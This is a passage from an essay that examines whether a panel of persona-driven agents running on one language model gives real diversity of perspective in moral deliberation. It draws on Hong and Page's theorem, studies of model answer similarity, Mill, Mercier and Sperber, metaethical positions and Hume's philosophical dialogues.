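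In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls Hong and Page's arguments fundamentally flawed and says they are an example of how mathematical language can obscure the truth. She also found that their theorem fails unless no two solutions have the same value, a condition they had not stated. Romaniega adds that the premises almost contain the conclusion, because they guarantee that somebody in the diverse group can always take the next step and they make the "best" team a set of clones. The premises also imply that the diverse group, unlike any real parliament, always agrees unanimously on the right answer.

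The replies to Thompson focus on Hong and Page's computer simulations. Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that the random teams in those simulations succeeded because they were diverse, not because they were random. Later simulations found that the best performers do better when similar solutions have similar values, but that diverse teams regain their advantage if the pool has more methods to draw on. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models don't reliably show when. The modest but useful point that remains is that someone's average score doesn't show what they would add to a team.

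A panel that runs on one model looks a lot like the team of clones. Personas are supposed to make its members different. But if the Kantian and consequentialist agents are faithful to their theories, they rank the solutions differently, and one agent's improvement may be a step backwards for the other. If they share the underlying model's ranking instead, they satisfy the theorem's premise of a common ranking but may get stuck in the same places. Stakeholder personas with a common goal, such as nurses and engineers planning an evacuation, fit the theorem better.

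### A new way of seeing, or a new emphasis

Hong and Page's argument holds only if a persona lets an agent take a step that the other agents can't. A persona might instead make the agent dwell on something that the model would have mentioned anyway.

Models often repeat themselves by default. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

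Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Answers to the same request look similar even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request doesn't explain all of their similarity. But neither study measured how varied people's answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. In a new test of 15 models, 80.5% of the answers used the river, and the rest were spread across many rarer images.

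Schaeffer and colleagues then gave the models the persona of a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of variety in the answers' wording and content nearly tripled. The most common idea made up a smaller share of the answers, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The persona seems to have changed the models' emphasis more than their perspective.

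Ferreira and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They gave agents personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and compared teams of near-identical personas with teams of very different ones. Agents with more varied personas didn't disagree more often in their first answers. Personas also lowered accuracy, and near-identical ones lowered it most, by 4 to 7 points on three tests. The models were small, and they answered questions with one right answer, where an odd persona can't help much.

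Personas widen the range of ideas in brainstorming. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the default model's ideas covered about 19 categories, compared with 23 for famous creative personas and 24 for ordinary personas. On the newer gpt-5.6-sol, ordinary personas still beat creative ones, but by less.

That one model plays every part may not matter much to someone reading the debate. If the deontologist agent points out that Ines's father can no longer release her from her promise, and she had not thought of that, the point is just as useful to her even if the model could have made it without a persona. It matters more to the designer, who could get the same point from a cheaper prompt. Personas also cannot supply a fact that is absent from both the model and the prompt. Giving each agent different documents or testimony would create a real difference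 between them.

### Reasoning under challenge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should welcome opposition because the opponent may be right or hold part of the truth. Even an opponent who is wrong forces others to understand why they believe what they do. His argument assumes that people make mistakes, that opponents offer something different, and that listeners can change their minds for good reasons.

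In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a psychological explanation. They argue that people reason mainly to justify themselves and to judge what others tell them. People easily find arguments for their own side and hardly check them, but they examine other people's arguments closely. On this account, people reason badly alone but well in a group that disagrees and wants the right answer, because the members check one another's arguments. About 10% of people working alone solve a well-known logic puzzle about turning over cards, compared with roughly three quarters of small groups in one experiment.

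Personas reproduce part of this arrangement, since each agent searches for arguments on its assigned side. GPT-6-sol agents also judged statements labeled as another participant's more harshly than statements labeled as their own. But this helps only if agents are harsher on bad arguments than on good ones, which the experiment couldn't show because it varied only the label. In the sealed monologues, agents changed sides about as much even though they had no challenger. A better test would give agents strong and weak objections under the same label and measure whether the strong ones change their positions more often.

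Shared blind spots are harder to fix. If the underlying model can't recognize why an objection matters, the critic won't raise it, and the other agents may not take it seriously if a person does. Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will defend them in earnest, not only from their own teachers. An agent is more like such a teacher than a sincere believer if changing one sentence in its prompt would make it argue the other side.

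### What "correct" means in ethics

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one option is correct, Hong and Page's theorem assumes that the agents agree on how to rank the possible solutions, and much of Mill's argument is about correcting errors. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers in the sense these arguments require.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, the arguments for group deliberation can apply to ethics, but nobody can check whether a model is right more than half the time on disputed questions. If a model were trained only on the writings of a society that took slavery for granted, twenty-five copies of it would probably endorse slavery almost unanimously, and their agreement would add nothing to the case for slavery.

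For relativists, a moral claim is true by the standards of a particular society, so a survey of that society would be better evidence than a simulated panel. Constructivists hold that the right answer is whatever a suitable procedure would produce, so the value of a simulation depends on which procedure they choose. T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. One thinker can work on that question alone, and a simulated debate might help. Jürgen Habermas requires real discussion among the people affected, which a simulation can't provide.

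Error theorists think that moral claims are attempts to describe moral facts that don't exist. On simple versions of expressivism, moral claims express attitudes instead of describing facts. On either view, there is no moral truth for a majority vote to identify.

### What a panel can do without moral truth

A panel can still widen the range of reasons that people consider. Whether or not there are moral facts, Ines may want to know how a move would affect her father's friendships, and she can decide for herself how much that matters. The danger is that all the agents may leave out the same reason, which a reader can't detect from the transcript.

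Agents can also check arguments for consistency. Suppose the deontologist agent argues that Ines must keep her promise because her father can no longer release her from it. Another agent could ask whether she would also have to keep a promise to let him go on driving. If not, the deontologist agent has to explain the difference. This check relies only on the rule that similar cases need similar treatment unless someone can point to a relevant difference, so it doesn't require a moral truth. A single agent could also run it on its own answer, without a panel.

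Deliberation can also aim at fairness between views. Supporters of a moral parliament can defend its division of influence as fair without claiming that it finds the truth. But equal turns and votes don't guarantee fairness if the underlying model writes better arguments for the side it favours. One way to check is the economist Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test", in which people who hold a view try to tell a statement by one of their own from an outsider's imitation. If Kantians can easily pick out the Kantian agent's statement but utilitarians can't pick out the utilitarian agent's, the panel has probably represented Kantianism less well.

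### One author, many characters

The best case for letting one model play every part is that philosophers have long done the same in written dialogues. David Hume wrote all three main speakers in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, and scholars still argue about which of them speaks for him. Readers value the book for its arguments and don't dismiss it because the speakers share an author. They also don't treat agreement among the characters at the end as independent evidence.

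A single author has some advantages over a group of people. No character wins by being louder, higher in rank or too proud to concede. The author can give every side the same skill and knowledge, and can include someone who would never be invited to a real meeting. A language model was trained on more defences of more positions than any human author has read, and it can write a new dialogue about Ines's exact situation in a few minutes.

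This is a strong defence of simulated debate as something to read, but it doesn't justify the vote at the end. The defence also depends on the author treating every side fairly. In Galileo's dialogue on astronomy, the defender of the old system is called Simplicio, and readers have suspected ever since that Galileo meant him to look simple. Hume, by contrast, sent a sample of his dialogue to his friend Gilbert Elliot in 1751 and asked for help strengthening the case for Cleanthes, who defends religion by pointing to design in nature. Designers could do the same by asking a Kantian to improve the Kantian agent's speeches before anyone else reads them.
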